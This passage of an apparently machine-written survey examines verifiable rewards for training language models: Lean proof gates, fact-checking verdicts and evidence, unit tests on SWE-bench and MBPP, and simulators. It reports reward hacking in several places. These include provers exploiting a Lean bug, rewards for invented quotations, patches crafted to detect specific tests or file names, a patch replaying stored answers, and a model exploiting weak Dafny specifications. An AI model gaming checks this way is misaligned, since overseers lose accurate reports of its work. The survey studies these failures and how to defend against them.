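BASE is most useful as a way to reduce computation in a system that does require proofs. Feng and Shi put it into a pipeline like FANS, which also had a language model check each translation. The number of translations for MATH-500 fell from 4,000 to 689, and accuracy rose from 88.2% to 88.6%. Accuracy fell from 62.7% to 61.4% on the AMC problems and did not change on AIME.

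### A proof as a gate in training

A model can train on its own majority answer without an answer key, but this rewards mistakes that are common. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) requires a Lean proof before rewarding the majority answer. For each of 7,500 problems from MATH, the model produces eight solutions. The system translates the most common answer into Lean, checks that the translation is consistent with the problem, and searches for a proof. If it finds one, every solution with that answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The system sends only one answer per problem to Lean, which limits the computation needed.

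The results were close to those from training with the true answers. The small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 using true answers and 32.64 using plain majority voting. Two other models averaged 31.85 and 43.90, compared with 31.53 and 43.90 using true answers. Differences of a few tenths mean little because the margins of error on individual benchmarks are mostly between half a point and three points.

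On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers the gate accepted were correct, and it accepted 88.0% of the correct answers. A language model acting as judge accepted more of the correct answers (96.1%), but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct. Rule checkers have much higher precision, but they need no translation step and they rely on reference answers, which this method is meant to do without.

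When Lean finds no proof, Chen and colleagues give the majority answer a slight penalty and base the reward for each other answer on how common it is among the remaining solutions. Suppose four of eight solutions give the unproved majority answer, three agree on another answer and one stands alone. With the settings used in training, the four get −0.0025 each, the three about +0.086 each and the last one −0.2475. The rewards add up to zero but still differ enough for the policy to learn something.

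On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, giving no reward in these cases lowered the average from 35.40 to 33.48, and rewarding the majority answer anyway lowered it to 28.26, well below plain majority voting. So the fallback contributed more than the gate for this model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gate contributed more. Plain majority voting scored 41.42, the gate with no fallback reward scored 43.23, and the full method scored 43.90.

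When the majority answer is right but the prover fails, the fallback penalizes the right answer and rewards the runner-up, which Lean hasn't checked. At a recall of 88.0%, this happens to about one correct majority answer in eight. The training results suggest that the policy can tolerate these errors, at least on problems like those in MATH.

### Checking the translation and the proof

Even benchmarks built to test theorem provers contain many faulty statements. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the computer could certify the fault, for example by finding numbers for which a supposed theorem is false. Several versions share the same problems and some warnings are false alarms, so the total number of warnings doesn't give an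 error rate.

Some faults make a problem easier. One statement covered an inequality but left out the second half of the exercise, which was to determine when equality holds. Another contained contradictory assumptions, so a prover could derive anything from them. Other faults make a problem impossible because the formal statement is false. Scores on such benchmarks can therefore be too high or too low. Some faults come from Lean's conventions, which give every operation a value, so 2/0 and the square root of −1 are both 0. A statement that doesn't exclude these cases may still look correct to a mathematician.

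Bad proofs can also be accepted, although a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal, cited by Gupta and Joshi, argues that a policy cannot trick a proof checker. Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug that let a command called `apply?` report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel's check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs to this bug. They expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any such loophole that raises their reward. The fault was in the software around the kernel, but a training program that checked only for the success message would still have given the reward.

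Anyone who sets up a check of this kind can catch many of these problems before trusting a verdict.

1. Look at the number types. Natural numbers are a warning sign wherever the problem involves subtraction or division.
2. Try to prove "false" from the assumptions, as Zhou's team did, and discard the statement if this succeeds.
3. Put in an answer that is certainly wrong and try to prove that. If 1/5 is provable for 16/64, the statement is useless for judging any answer. With BASE's editing method, this extra test costs no further translation.
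4. Evaluate the statement numerically where possible. The left side of the natural-number version of 16/64 comes out as 0, which is plainly not a quarter. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports that numerical tests and tests for contradictory assumptions found errors that every language model judge had missed. Such tests only work on statements that a computer can evaluate or that already have complete proofs.
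5. Have a person compare a sample of the accepted statements with the original problems, looking for missing conditions and dropped parts of the question.
6. Inspect the proof. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands for a missing proof, and a file that contains it still compiles with a warning. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's output compiled for 15.1% of statements, but only 7.3% had proofs without a `sorry`. It is also worth listing the axioms that a proof relies on, since one that assumes its own conclusion as an axiom proves nothing. Lean's developers and users have released a tool called comparator that enforces stricter rules of this kind.

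### What never reaches the kernel

The kernel checks every step of the formal proof, which is more than a human marker does with a long solution. But the prover wrote those steps, and in most of these systems it used only the problem and the final answer, not the model's reasoning trace. Solutions A and B therefore lead to the same statement and the same proof.

Zhou's method is a partial exception, because it translates the model's working into a proof sketch and has an automatic prover fill the gaps. When Zhou and colleagues left out the working and checked only the answer, the share of problems solved fell only slightly, from 31.9% to 29.2% in number theory and by about a percentage point or less in algebra and prealgebra. But on one problem about least common multiples, which the prover could not solve without help, solutions that gave the right answer without justification failed the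 check. On harder problems, checking a sketch might therefore reward solutions that contain real reasoning, though the prover can still fill a gap that the model never noticed.

Translating individual steps, as *Safe* (2025) does, would not automatically catch B's error either. That method takes the expression before a step as given and requires a proof of the one after it. B's step from 16/64 to 1/4 would pass because the two fractions are equal. To expose the error, the translator would have to state the rule B relied on, which is that crossing out a shared digit preserves the value of a fraction. Lean could then refute the rule with 12/24.

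In research mathematics, too, proving a statement differs from explaining it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. That makes the hypothesis certain, but nobody can read 17 million lines to learn why it is true. A version of 76,000 lines followed within days, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The shorter version establishes the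 same theorem with the same certainty and gives mathematicians a better chance of working out why it holds, but a proof of either length can leave out how Alpöge and Claude found it.

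## Checking a verdict against evidence labels

A model may have to judge whether an encyclopedia supports a claim about a riot, or whether researchers randomized a clinical trial properly. A theorem prover can't decide such questions. Instead, the model picks a *verdict* from a short list of labels, and a program checks it against a *gold verdict*, the reference answer, which usually comes from a human annotator. Some datasets also record *gold evidence*, the passages that justify the gold verdict, so the program can check some of the grounds for an answer too.

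### Claims, verdicts and evidence

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of the same name with 185,445 claims. Much later work copies its design. Annotators wrote the claims by rephrasing or altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators who didn't know the original sentence then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For the first two labels, they also selected the sentences that supported or refuted the claim.

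One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the US. The gold verdict is "supported", and the gold evidence is two sentences from different pages, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and the other giving that county's rank by population.

The label "not enough information" means that nothing in Wikipedia settles the claim. A model that searches badly and finds nothing may well choose the same label, and checking the verdict doesn't distinguish the two cases.

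Claims outside such datasets often fit the labels badly. Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues point out in *CO-FACTCHECKER* (2026) that many misleading claims mix true and false elements, and that the fact-checking site Snopes has labels such as "mixture" and "mostly false" for them. Because these labels are so close in meaning, an automated checker will reject some verdicts that a reasonable fact-checker would defend.

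### What counts as correct

The designer has to decide how much the evidence matters to the score:

1. Count the verdict alone.
2. Score the verdict and the evidence separately and add the two, so that a model can earn partial credit for either.
3. Count a correct verdict only if the model also found the evidence. FEVER's official score requires one complete set of gold sentences for "supported" and "refuted", and no evidence for "not enough information".

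Requiring evidence can lower a score a great deal. The first system that Thorne's team built got 50.9% of verdicts right, but only 31.9% with the evidence requirement. More than a third of its correct verdicts therefore came without a complete set of gold sentences. In a competition that the team ran later that year, the best entry scored 68.2% without the requirement and 64.2% with it.

*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) describes a competition with a lower threshold, in which a verdict counts once the evidence score reaches 0.3. The score is a language model's judgment of how much of the gold evidence the system found, so a system can pass with less than a third of it.

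Nobody has gold evidence for a new claim, but a system can still check whether a verdict agrees with the passages the model cites. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) changes a verdict to "not enough information" if, for example, the model answers "supported" but reports that its evidence doesn't cover the whole claim.

### How many correct verdicts are guesses

With only three labels, a checker accepts many lucky guesses. Suppose a model determines the correct verdict for 55% of claims and picks a label at random for the other 45%. A third of those picks will be right, which adds 15 points, so the model scores 70%. About 21% of its correct verdicts (15 out of 70) are guesses.

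A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest evenly among m labels has an accuracy of k + (1 − k)/m. In the table, k is fixed at 55% and m varies.

| Possible answers | Accuracy | Share of correct answers that are guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.5% | 29% |
| 3 | 70.0% | 21% |
| 4 | 66.3% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 55.0% | 0.1% |

The last row resembles AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

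Requiring evidence reduces the credit a model gets for guessing, but training can teach the model to regain that credit by answering "not enough information" whenever it is unsure. If the model in the example still guesses evenly, its guesses of "supported" and "refuted" score nothing because it has no evidence to go with them. Only its correct guesses of "not enough information" count. If the three labels are equally common among the claims it doesn't know, those guesses add 5 points, and about 8% of its correct verdicts are lucky. If it instead answers "not enough information" for all of those claims, it gets the full 15 points back, and the share of lucky verdicts returns to 21%.

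### Predicting the verdict from the claim alone

Models can also do better than random guessing without looking at the evidence. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained a classifier on FEVER claims alone. It got 61.7% of verdicts right, compared with 33.3% by chance. The annotators had often made false claims by adding a negation, so 83% of the training claims containing "did not" were labeled "refuted".

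To remove this shortcut, Schuster and colleagues wrote new claims and new evidence so that each claim appeared once with evidence for it and once with evidence against it. The wording of a claim therefore no longer helped a model predict the verdict. Three models that had scored between 81% and 86% on ordinary FEVER claims all scored below 60% on the new pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

The size of the shortcut depends on how the annotators made the dataset. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to FEVER that adds evidence from tables, a classifier that saw only the claim reached 58%, barely above the 56% it would get by always choosing the most common label. The corresponding figures in *AmbiFC* (2021) were 71.7% and 68.6%.

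Anyone planning to use verdicts as a check can run the same test on their own data by training a small classifier on the claims alone and comparing its accuracy with that of always giving the most common label. If the classifier does much better, a correct verdict is weak evidence that a model read the source. Swapping in evidence for the opposite conclusion is a more direct test, because a model that relies on the evidence should change its verdict.

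### Gold evidence is often incomplete

An evidence requirement reduces the value of guesses and shortcuts, but it also rejects good work when the gold evidence is incomplete. Thorne's team had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could settle any of the claims in a sample. The regular annotators had found only 72% of these sentences. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert added 34 sentences, most of them from lists of his films.

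Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) report in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* that, after the competition, volunteers and organizers re-examined 618 claims that at least one system had apparently got wrong. They found 308 new sets of valid evidence and 87 claims labelled "not enough information" for which Wikipedia did have enough. The sample favoured claims that many systems had missed, so the error rate across the whole dataset is probably lower than in this sample.

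When a claim has several valid sets of evidence, a scorer should accept any one of them. FEVER's scorer does this for the sets that annotators recorded. *Ev2R* (2024) discusses two looser methods. One measures how much of the gold evidence the model's evidence covers. It tolerates extra passages but still penalizes a good passage that replaces a gold one. The other checks whether the model's evidence leads to the same verdict as the gold evidence. It accepts valid alternatives, but it judges the evidence by the verdict, which has only a few possible values.

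Written explanations vary even more than evidence does. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave three models 84 false claims that misrepresented real studies, and compared the models' explanations with those of expert reviewers. Where GPT-5's verdict was correct, they split its explanation into separate arguments, 158 in all. Of these, 19.0% matched an expert's argument, and 81.6% either matched or passed a check that they were true to the study and sufficient for the verdict. A scorer that required a match would therefore have rejected most of the sound arguments.

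The other 18.4% failed the check even though the verdict was right. This figure is rough because one author checked the arguments against the studies, and the three models under test judged whether the arguments were sufficient. Verdict accuracy is also hard to interpret here because every claim was false, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%.

### Rewarding the evidence in training

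He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, put the evidence into the reward. They trained small models to search a collection of texts up to three times per claim, and then to give a verdict and list the passages behind it. The reward has three parts:

reward = 2w (only if the verdict is correct) + |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G| + format

P is the set of passages the model cites, and G is the gold set. The middle term measures their overlap and is 1 only if the two sets are identical. The format term is 1 if the output follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. The weight w is 1 if the model found all the gold passages, 0.5 if it found more than half but not all, and 0 otherwise, except that w is 1 whenever the gold verdict is "not enough information".

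Here is what the formula would pay for five answers to the claim about the riots, which has two gold sentences.

| Answer | Verdict | Evidence | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, citing both sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Supported, citing both and two irrelevant ones | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Refuted, citing both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Supported, citing one | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Supported, citing nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

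A correct verdict with half the evidence scores lower than a wrong verdict with all of it. This discourages lucky guesses, but it also penalizes a model that finds a valid sentence the annotators missed.

After training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got both the verdict and the evidence right on 49.1% of FEVER claims, up from 19.0%. Verdict accuracy rose only from 62.8% to 69.6%, so checking the verdict alone would have missed most of the improvement.

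The exemption for "not enough information" makes the results on other datasets harder to interpret. If the labels are equally common, a model that has found no evidence earns on average two thirds of a point from the verdict term by choosing this label, and nothing by choosing either of the others. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the model's score for claims with this label rose from 63.7% to 90.3%, but its scores for supported and contradicted claims reached only 11.4% and 14.8%. The exempt label accounts for about 30 of the 38.8 points in the overall SciFact score. On FEVER, by contrast, nearly all the improvement came from supported and refuted claims, which require evidence.

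He and colleagues also removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. Without the overlap term, the quality of the evidence improved for about 40 training steps and then declined. Without the weight w, the Qwen model began to skip gold evidence after about 60 steps, even though the overlap term still rewarded it for finding some. Both results suggest that a model will stop looking for evidence if it can get enough reward without it.

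The team kept only training examples for which GPT-4o gave the gold verdict and cited exactly the gold evidence, about 70% of the total. This filter removed faulty examples, such as a claim about an event called Honda Racing whose only gold evidence described a motorcycle called the Honda Winner. It also removed claims that GPT-4o got wrong and claims for which it found different but valid evidence, so the method may work less well on unfiltered data.

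### When a step score checks only the form

A reward can appear to assess reasoning without checking its content. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide whether a source supports a claim and to write a structured report. The report pairs parts of the claim with quotations from the source, gives the reasoning in steps and, for an unsupported claim, names the type of error and suggests a fix. The quotations and reasoning make up 60% of the main reward, and the verdict makes up 15%. A correct verdict with poor reasoning receives about 0.28, while a wrong verdict with good reasoning receives about 0.63.

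The appendix shows how the program scores reasoning. It gives points for a quotation if the field isn't empty, the length is within limits and the status is one of three permitted words. It never looks for the quotation in the source, so an invented one can earn full marks. The steps get points for a permitted judgement and an explanation of at least ten characters. During training, the quotation score rose from 0.917 to 0.997, which shows that the model learned to meet these format requirements. Searching the source for each quotation would be an easy improvement.

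The verdicts' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 64.9 to 69.0, whereas training on the verdict alone brought no gain. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward's finer scale, because a reward of 0 or 1 gave most attempts at a claim the same score and left the model little to learn from.

The reward also made the model reject claims too readily. After training, it rejected 35.9% of the claims that the source supported, up from 31.8%. This happened because naming an error scores higher on average when the verdict is uncertain. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to a claim being supported or unsupported. If it names an error and a fix, it scores 1 if the claim is unsupported and 0.3 if it is supported, an average of 0.65. If it names no error, it scores 1 if the claim is supported and 0 if it isn't, an average of 0.5.

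### Judging the risk of bias in clinical trials

Medical reviewers who combine the results of many trials first judge whether flaws in each trial could have distorted its results. They rate the risk of each of several kinds of bias as low, moderate or high. Published guidelines set out the questions to ask and how the answers determine the rating, so a program can check the steps. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, used this to compare training on the rating alone with training on the steps as well.

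For bias in how the researchers assigned patients to groups, the decision tree asks four questions:

1. Does the paper report how the researchers randomized patients? If not, the risk is moderate.
2. Was the method truly random? If not, the risk is high.
3. Could someone have predicted the sequence of assignments? If so, the risk is moderate.
4. Is there a likely imbalance between the groups at the start? If so, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.

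Two paths lead to "moderate". If a trial used a random but predictable sequence, a model that overlooks the description of the method will stop at the first question and still give the correct rating, much as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, through flawed reasoning. Only one path leads to "low", so that rating is better evidence of the steps the model took, provided it followed the tree.

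Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards, using GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. The table gives results on 1,846 test items. The F1 score here averages over the three ratings, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one.

| Reward | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.9% | 31.6 |
| Final rating only | 81.5% | 70.2 |
| Final rating and the right sequence of questions | 83.1% | 71.8 |
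| Final rating, sequence and answers to the questions | 87.9% | 76.7 |
| Sequence and answers, without the final rating | 40.2% | 35.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the final rating alone. Adding the step labels raised accuracy by another 6.4 points, mostly from checking the answers to the questions and not just their order.

The gain was smaller on two other test sets. It was 2.1 points on 906 items from Cochrane reviews, a leading series of medical reviews, and 3.9 points on 2,489 items from other reviews. The 2.1-point gain could easily be chance. These two sets may be a better guide than the main test, because the team drew its training data from the same family of datasets as the main test and doesn't explain how it kept the training and test items separate.

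The last row is surprising because correct answers to the questions determine the rating. Either the model didn't learn the steps, or it learned them and then gave ratings that didn't follow from them. Pronesti and colleagues don't report how often the model answered the questions correctly, which would distinguish the two. They also don't report how accurate the ratings would be if a program derived them from the model's answers, although the tree makes this easy to compute.

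*Coherence* is the share of items on which the model's rating follows from its own answers. The model trained on steps and ratings scored 89.5%, while three much larger models without this training scored between 36.2% and 50.7%. Neither the comparison nor the appendices include a score for the model trained on the final rating alone, so the results don't show whether the step labels made the model more coherent than outcome training would have.

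The accuracy figures don't quite fit together either. By the paper's formula, 75.0% of all items were both coherent and correct. Even if the 10.5% of items that were incoherent all had correct ratings, total accuracy would be at most 85.5%, but the paper reports 87.9%. The text instead defines the 75.0% as a share of the coherent items only, which makes the gap larger.

The step labels may also be unreliable. A program compares the model's answers with them by fixed rules, but a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the labels. The prompt in the appendix gave it the reviewers' rating and asked it to justify that rating, so it could choose answers that led there even if the trial report didn't support them. Two master's students in language processing checked 20 of its traces and found that every path was valid and 96.7% of the labels were correct. With a sample of only 20, the true rate of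 invalid paths could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

Llama also wrote a reason for each label, but the team didn't use the reasons in training. In the appendix's example, Llama labels a trial's sequence "unpredictable" partly because the researchers put the assignments in sealed, opaque envelopes. The guidelines treat envelopes as part of a separate question, whether the staff enrolling patients could find out the next assignment. The label may well be right, since a computer had generated the sequence. The scoring program would accept "unpredictable" whatever reason came before it, so the policy can get credit for a step despite faulty reasoning, just as it can for the final rating.

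## Running the output: unit tests and simulators

If a model's output is a program or an action, a checker can run it and evaluate what happens, rather than checking only what the model wrote, as in the previous sections. This suits tasks with many acceptable answers, because nobody has to write down the right program or move in advance.

### What a test suite covers

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test suite accepts any program that passes every test, including programs that fail on untested inputs.

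Suppose a model has to write a function that puts a fraction in lowest terms. Its two-line function appears below, followed by the three tests.

```python
def lowest_terms(n, d):
    return n // 10, d % 10

assert lowest_terms(16, 64) == (1, 4)
assert lowest_terms(19, 95) == (1, 5)
assert lowest_terms(26, 65) == (2, 5)
```

The function keeps the first digit of the numerator and the last digit of the denominator, which is solution B's method of crossing out the shared digit. It passes all three tests but would fail a fourth, on 12/24, where it returns 1/4 instead of 1/2.

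An answer checker has to accept solution B. But a program applies its method to every input, so a method that doesn't work in general gives a wrong result on some input, which a tester can look for. Accepting this function is therefore a false positive that better tests would prevent.

These three tests are unlucky because they use the only three of the 360 fractions of this form that the method reduces correctly. A test picked at random from the 360 would almost certainly catch the fault. Rarer faults are harder to find. If a fault affects a share p of all inputs, k random tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. For a fault that affects 1% of inputs, three tests miss it 97% of the time and 105 tests miss it 35% of the time. Good testers improve these odds by including inputs that are likely to cause errors, such as zero, negative numbers and empty lists.

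HumanEval and MBPP, two early benchmarks of short Python functions, had few tests per problem. In 2023, the EvalPlus project expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts, by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. About 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong. EvalPlus also raised the average number of tests per MBPP problem from 3.1 to 105.4. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled programs from a small coding model and found that 15.3% of those that passed MBPP's original tests failed the extra ones.

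### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models on larger programs. Its tasks are reported faults, called issues, from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, the model must write a patch, a change to the code that fixes the fault. The patch should make certain failing tests pass without breaking tests that already passed. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the tasks and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

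*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the SWE-bench checker runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. If a patch breaks something that another test file covers, the checker still accepts it.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often wrong patches pass a task's tests. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4 was given the issue, the tests that the patch had to pass and the start of the developers' fix, and wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. The first version of the paper (June 2026) reported that a known-wrong patch passed on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, a figure that Gupta and Joshi quote. The revised version (November 2026) lowers it to 22.4%, or 11 of 49 tasks. On three other tasks, the only "wrong" patches that passed were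 the developers' own fix.

The wrong patches are often crude. One checks whether a particular test function is running and, if so, changes its behaviour. Another sets encryption options only for the exact file names that appear in the test.

The rate depends heavily on the attacker. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it rose to an average of 57.8% over three runs. This figure counts any passing patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix on some input, though such a patch isn't always wrong. On 21.8% of tasks, the difference appeared on an input that the issue describes, which is much stronger evidence that the patch is wrong. Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset and dropped one, so all 49 come from two projects and may not represent the other ten.

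An attacker looks for gaps in the tests, whereas most models try to solve the task, so Rajan also examined a public set of patches that had passed their tests and that developers had then used to train a coding agent. Of the 873 patches that weren't textually identical to the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different result from it on a case described in the issue. A language model reviewed these and labeled 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes. A second model gave nearly all of those the same label but also labeled others as wrong, which would bring the rate to 10.5%, though no person checked the labels.

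In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests. They added tests for code that the existing ones missed, then generated plausible wrong patches and added more tests to catch them. Among previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, 19.78% failed the stronger tests. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

This estimate depends on whether the new tests are fair. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu's team found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required some peculiarity of the developers' patch. The team revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation.

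### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, neither of which is that the tests accept wrong patches.

Unit tests can reject correct patches. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required an implementation detail that the description didn't specify. For example, one test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a patch that gives the function another name fails immediately. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked features that weren't in the description. For example, one description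 covers a single fault, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

These percentages apply only to the 138 hard tasks, but 59.4% of those is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

The other reason is that models had seen the answers in training. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the developers' patch or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning trace shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. A test that rejects most honest solutions can therefore reward a model for memorizing the original.

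OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an extensive repair in which an automated audit flagged 387 of the 731 tasks for engineers to revise. Rajan ran one round of attacks on 100 tasks from the repaired version, and wrong patches still passed the tests on 23 of them.

Training sets have similar problems. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set for coding agents. Wherever a test looked too strict, an agent wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the reference solution in the detail in question, and then ran the tests. The audit found a test that rejected a correct patch in 1,091 tasks, or 48%. Agents built on two different model families agreed on 963 of these. Gupta and Joshi's generalization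 that test suites mostly err by accepting faulty programs fits short functions better than whole software projects.

### Training on a leaky test suite

Rajan's audit did not determine whether training on weak tests makes a model worse at programming. Zhang tested this in a preregistered experiment, meaning that Zhang wrote down the main measurements and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

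Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct in two ways, both using the same 250 MBPP problems, five random seeds and 400 training steps. In the "leaky" runs, a program earned a reward if it passed MBPP's original tests. In the "hardened" runs, it had to pass the EvalPlus tests instead. Zhang then tested all the models on 292 new problems using the EvalPlus tests.

The leaky runs earned 8.37 points more reward than the hardened runs during training. On the new problems, the hardened runs scored only 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The leaky runs' higher training reward therefore came from the weaker tests and was not evidence of greater ability.

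Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points, and the results showed with 95% confidence that the loss was below 0.75 points. That is reassuring, but training improved the models by only about 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the benefit.

About 15% of the rewarded programs in the leaky runs, or 2,821 programs, failed the EvalPlus tests. Zhang classified all of them under written rules, with a person ruling on each problem, and verified 1,342 (47.57%) as wrong. An earlier version of the rules had put the share at 68.84%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster on certain problems. In the other cases, the EvalPlus tests had rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem didn't allow, required a particular convention or hit a time or memory limit. Counting every EvalPlus failure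 as a wrong program would therefore overestimate the number of wrong programs by about a factor of two.

Rewarding more than a thousand wrong programs probably did little harm because the model didn't learn to produce more of them. The share of rewarded programs that failed the EvalPlus tests stayed at about 15% throughout. The untrained model already made the same mistakes on the same problems. When a right and a wrong program for one problem both pass, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the wrong one. The reward can favour a wrong program only when every passing program is wrong. In 11.9% of the groups of eight attempts with at least one passing program, all the passing programs failed the EvalPlus tests.

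Two other small models gave similar results, with 45.37% and 62.78% of the suspect programs verified as wrong. Zhang also trained both models for 800 steps and found no growth in the problem, though the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in one of them.

These findings cover models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing short functions. Larger agents working on whole projects have more opportunities to exploit a test. In the data used to train a 32-billion-parameter agent, Rajan found a patch that recognizes the test's random numbers and returns answers from a stored table. Zhang found nothing like this.

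A check that took little compute showed, before training, which problems had tests that would reward incorrect programs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and calculated, among those that passed the original tests, the share that failed the larger suite. This share had a correlation of 0.80 with the same share during training. On the 77 problems that the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs later failed the EvalPlus tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the tests for 18 problems would have removed about half of these cases.

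### Checking a suite before relying on it

Tests can be too weak and too strict at once, so a designer should look for both faults.

1. Run the reference solution, which must pass, and the unfixed program, which must fail. Repeat this after every change to the tests. Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to block wrong patches also rejected the reference solution.
2. Run plausible wrong programs, such as the digit-cancelling function. If one passes, a test is missing.
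3. Run correct programs that work differently from the reference. If one fails, either relax the test or add the missing requirement to the task description.
4. Sample some programs from the model before training and compare the suite's verdicts with those of a larger suite. Read the disagreements, because either suite may be wrong.
5. Keep the test files where the model can't edit them.

No finite test suite can cover every input to most programs, but a program verifier such as Dafny can, because it proves that the code meets a formal specification. Someone still has to write that specification, and a loose one lets faulty programs through, just as a mistranslated theorem does. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, used Dafny's verification results as a training reward. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model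 had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its attempts using Dafny's error messages. On the remaining tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

### From a proposal to a simulated result

A simulator is a program that works out what would happen if someone carried out a proposal. The checker extracts the proposal from the model's output and rejects it if it's invalid, such as an illegal chess move. Otherwise, it sets up a starting state, runs the simulation and scores the result.

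| Proposal | Starting state | What the simulator works out | Possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess move | A position | The position after the move and the likely play from there | Estimated chance of winning |
| Digital circuit | Input signals | Output signals | Share of outputs that are correct |
| Control plan for a robot arm | The arm's position and speed | The arm's path | Distance from the target at the end |
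| Predicted result of an experiment | The experimental conditions | The result according to a scientific model | Gap between the prediction and that result |

Small digital circuits are the easiest outputs to check. A circuit that adds two 4-bit numbers has only 256 possible inputs, so a simulator can try them all. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, so the simulator can try only a sample, as a test suite does.

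Most simulators can give a graded score instead of just a pass or fail. This helps training because a policy that fails every time can still learn which failures came closest.

### Better chess moves with worse explanations

Chess is convenient for studying what a simulator's score leaves out, because chess engines play far better than any human and can check many of the claims a model makes while choosing a move, as well as the move itself.

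In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained two 8-billion-parameter models to imitate 10,000 written analyses built from the output of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Each analysis covers up to three moves, with any capture or check, a predicted continuation and an estimated chance of winning for each, and then names the best move. The team then trained the models by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding both the chosen move and the output format. The reward for the move was its chance of winning, as estimated by a small neural network rather than by Stockfish itself.

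Kim and colleagues measured four things on new puzzles:

- Best move is the share of positions in which the model chose Stockfish's top move. There were 27 legal moves on average.
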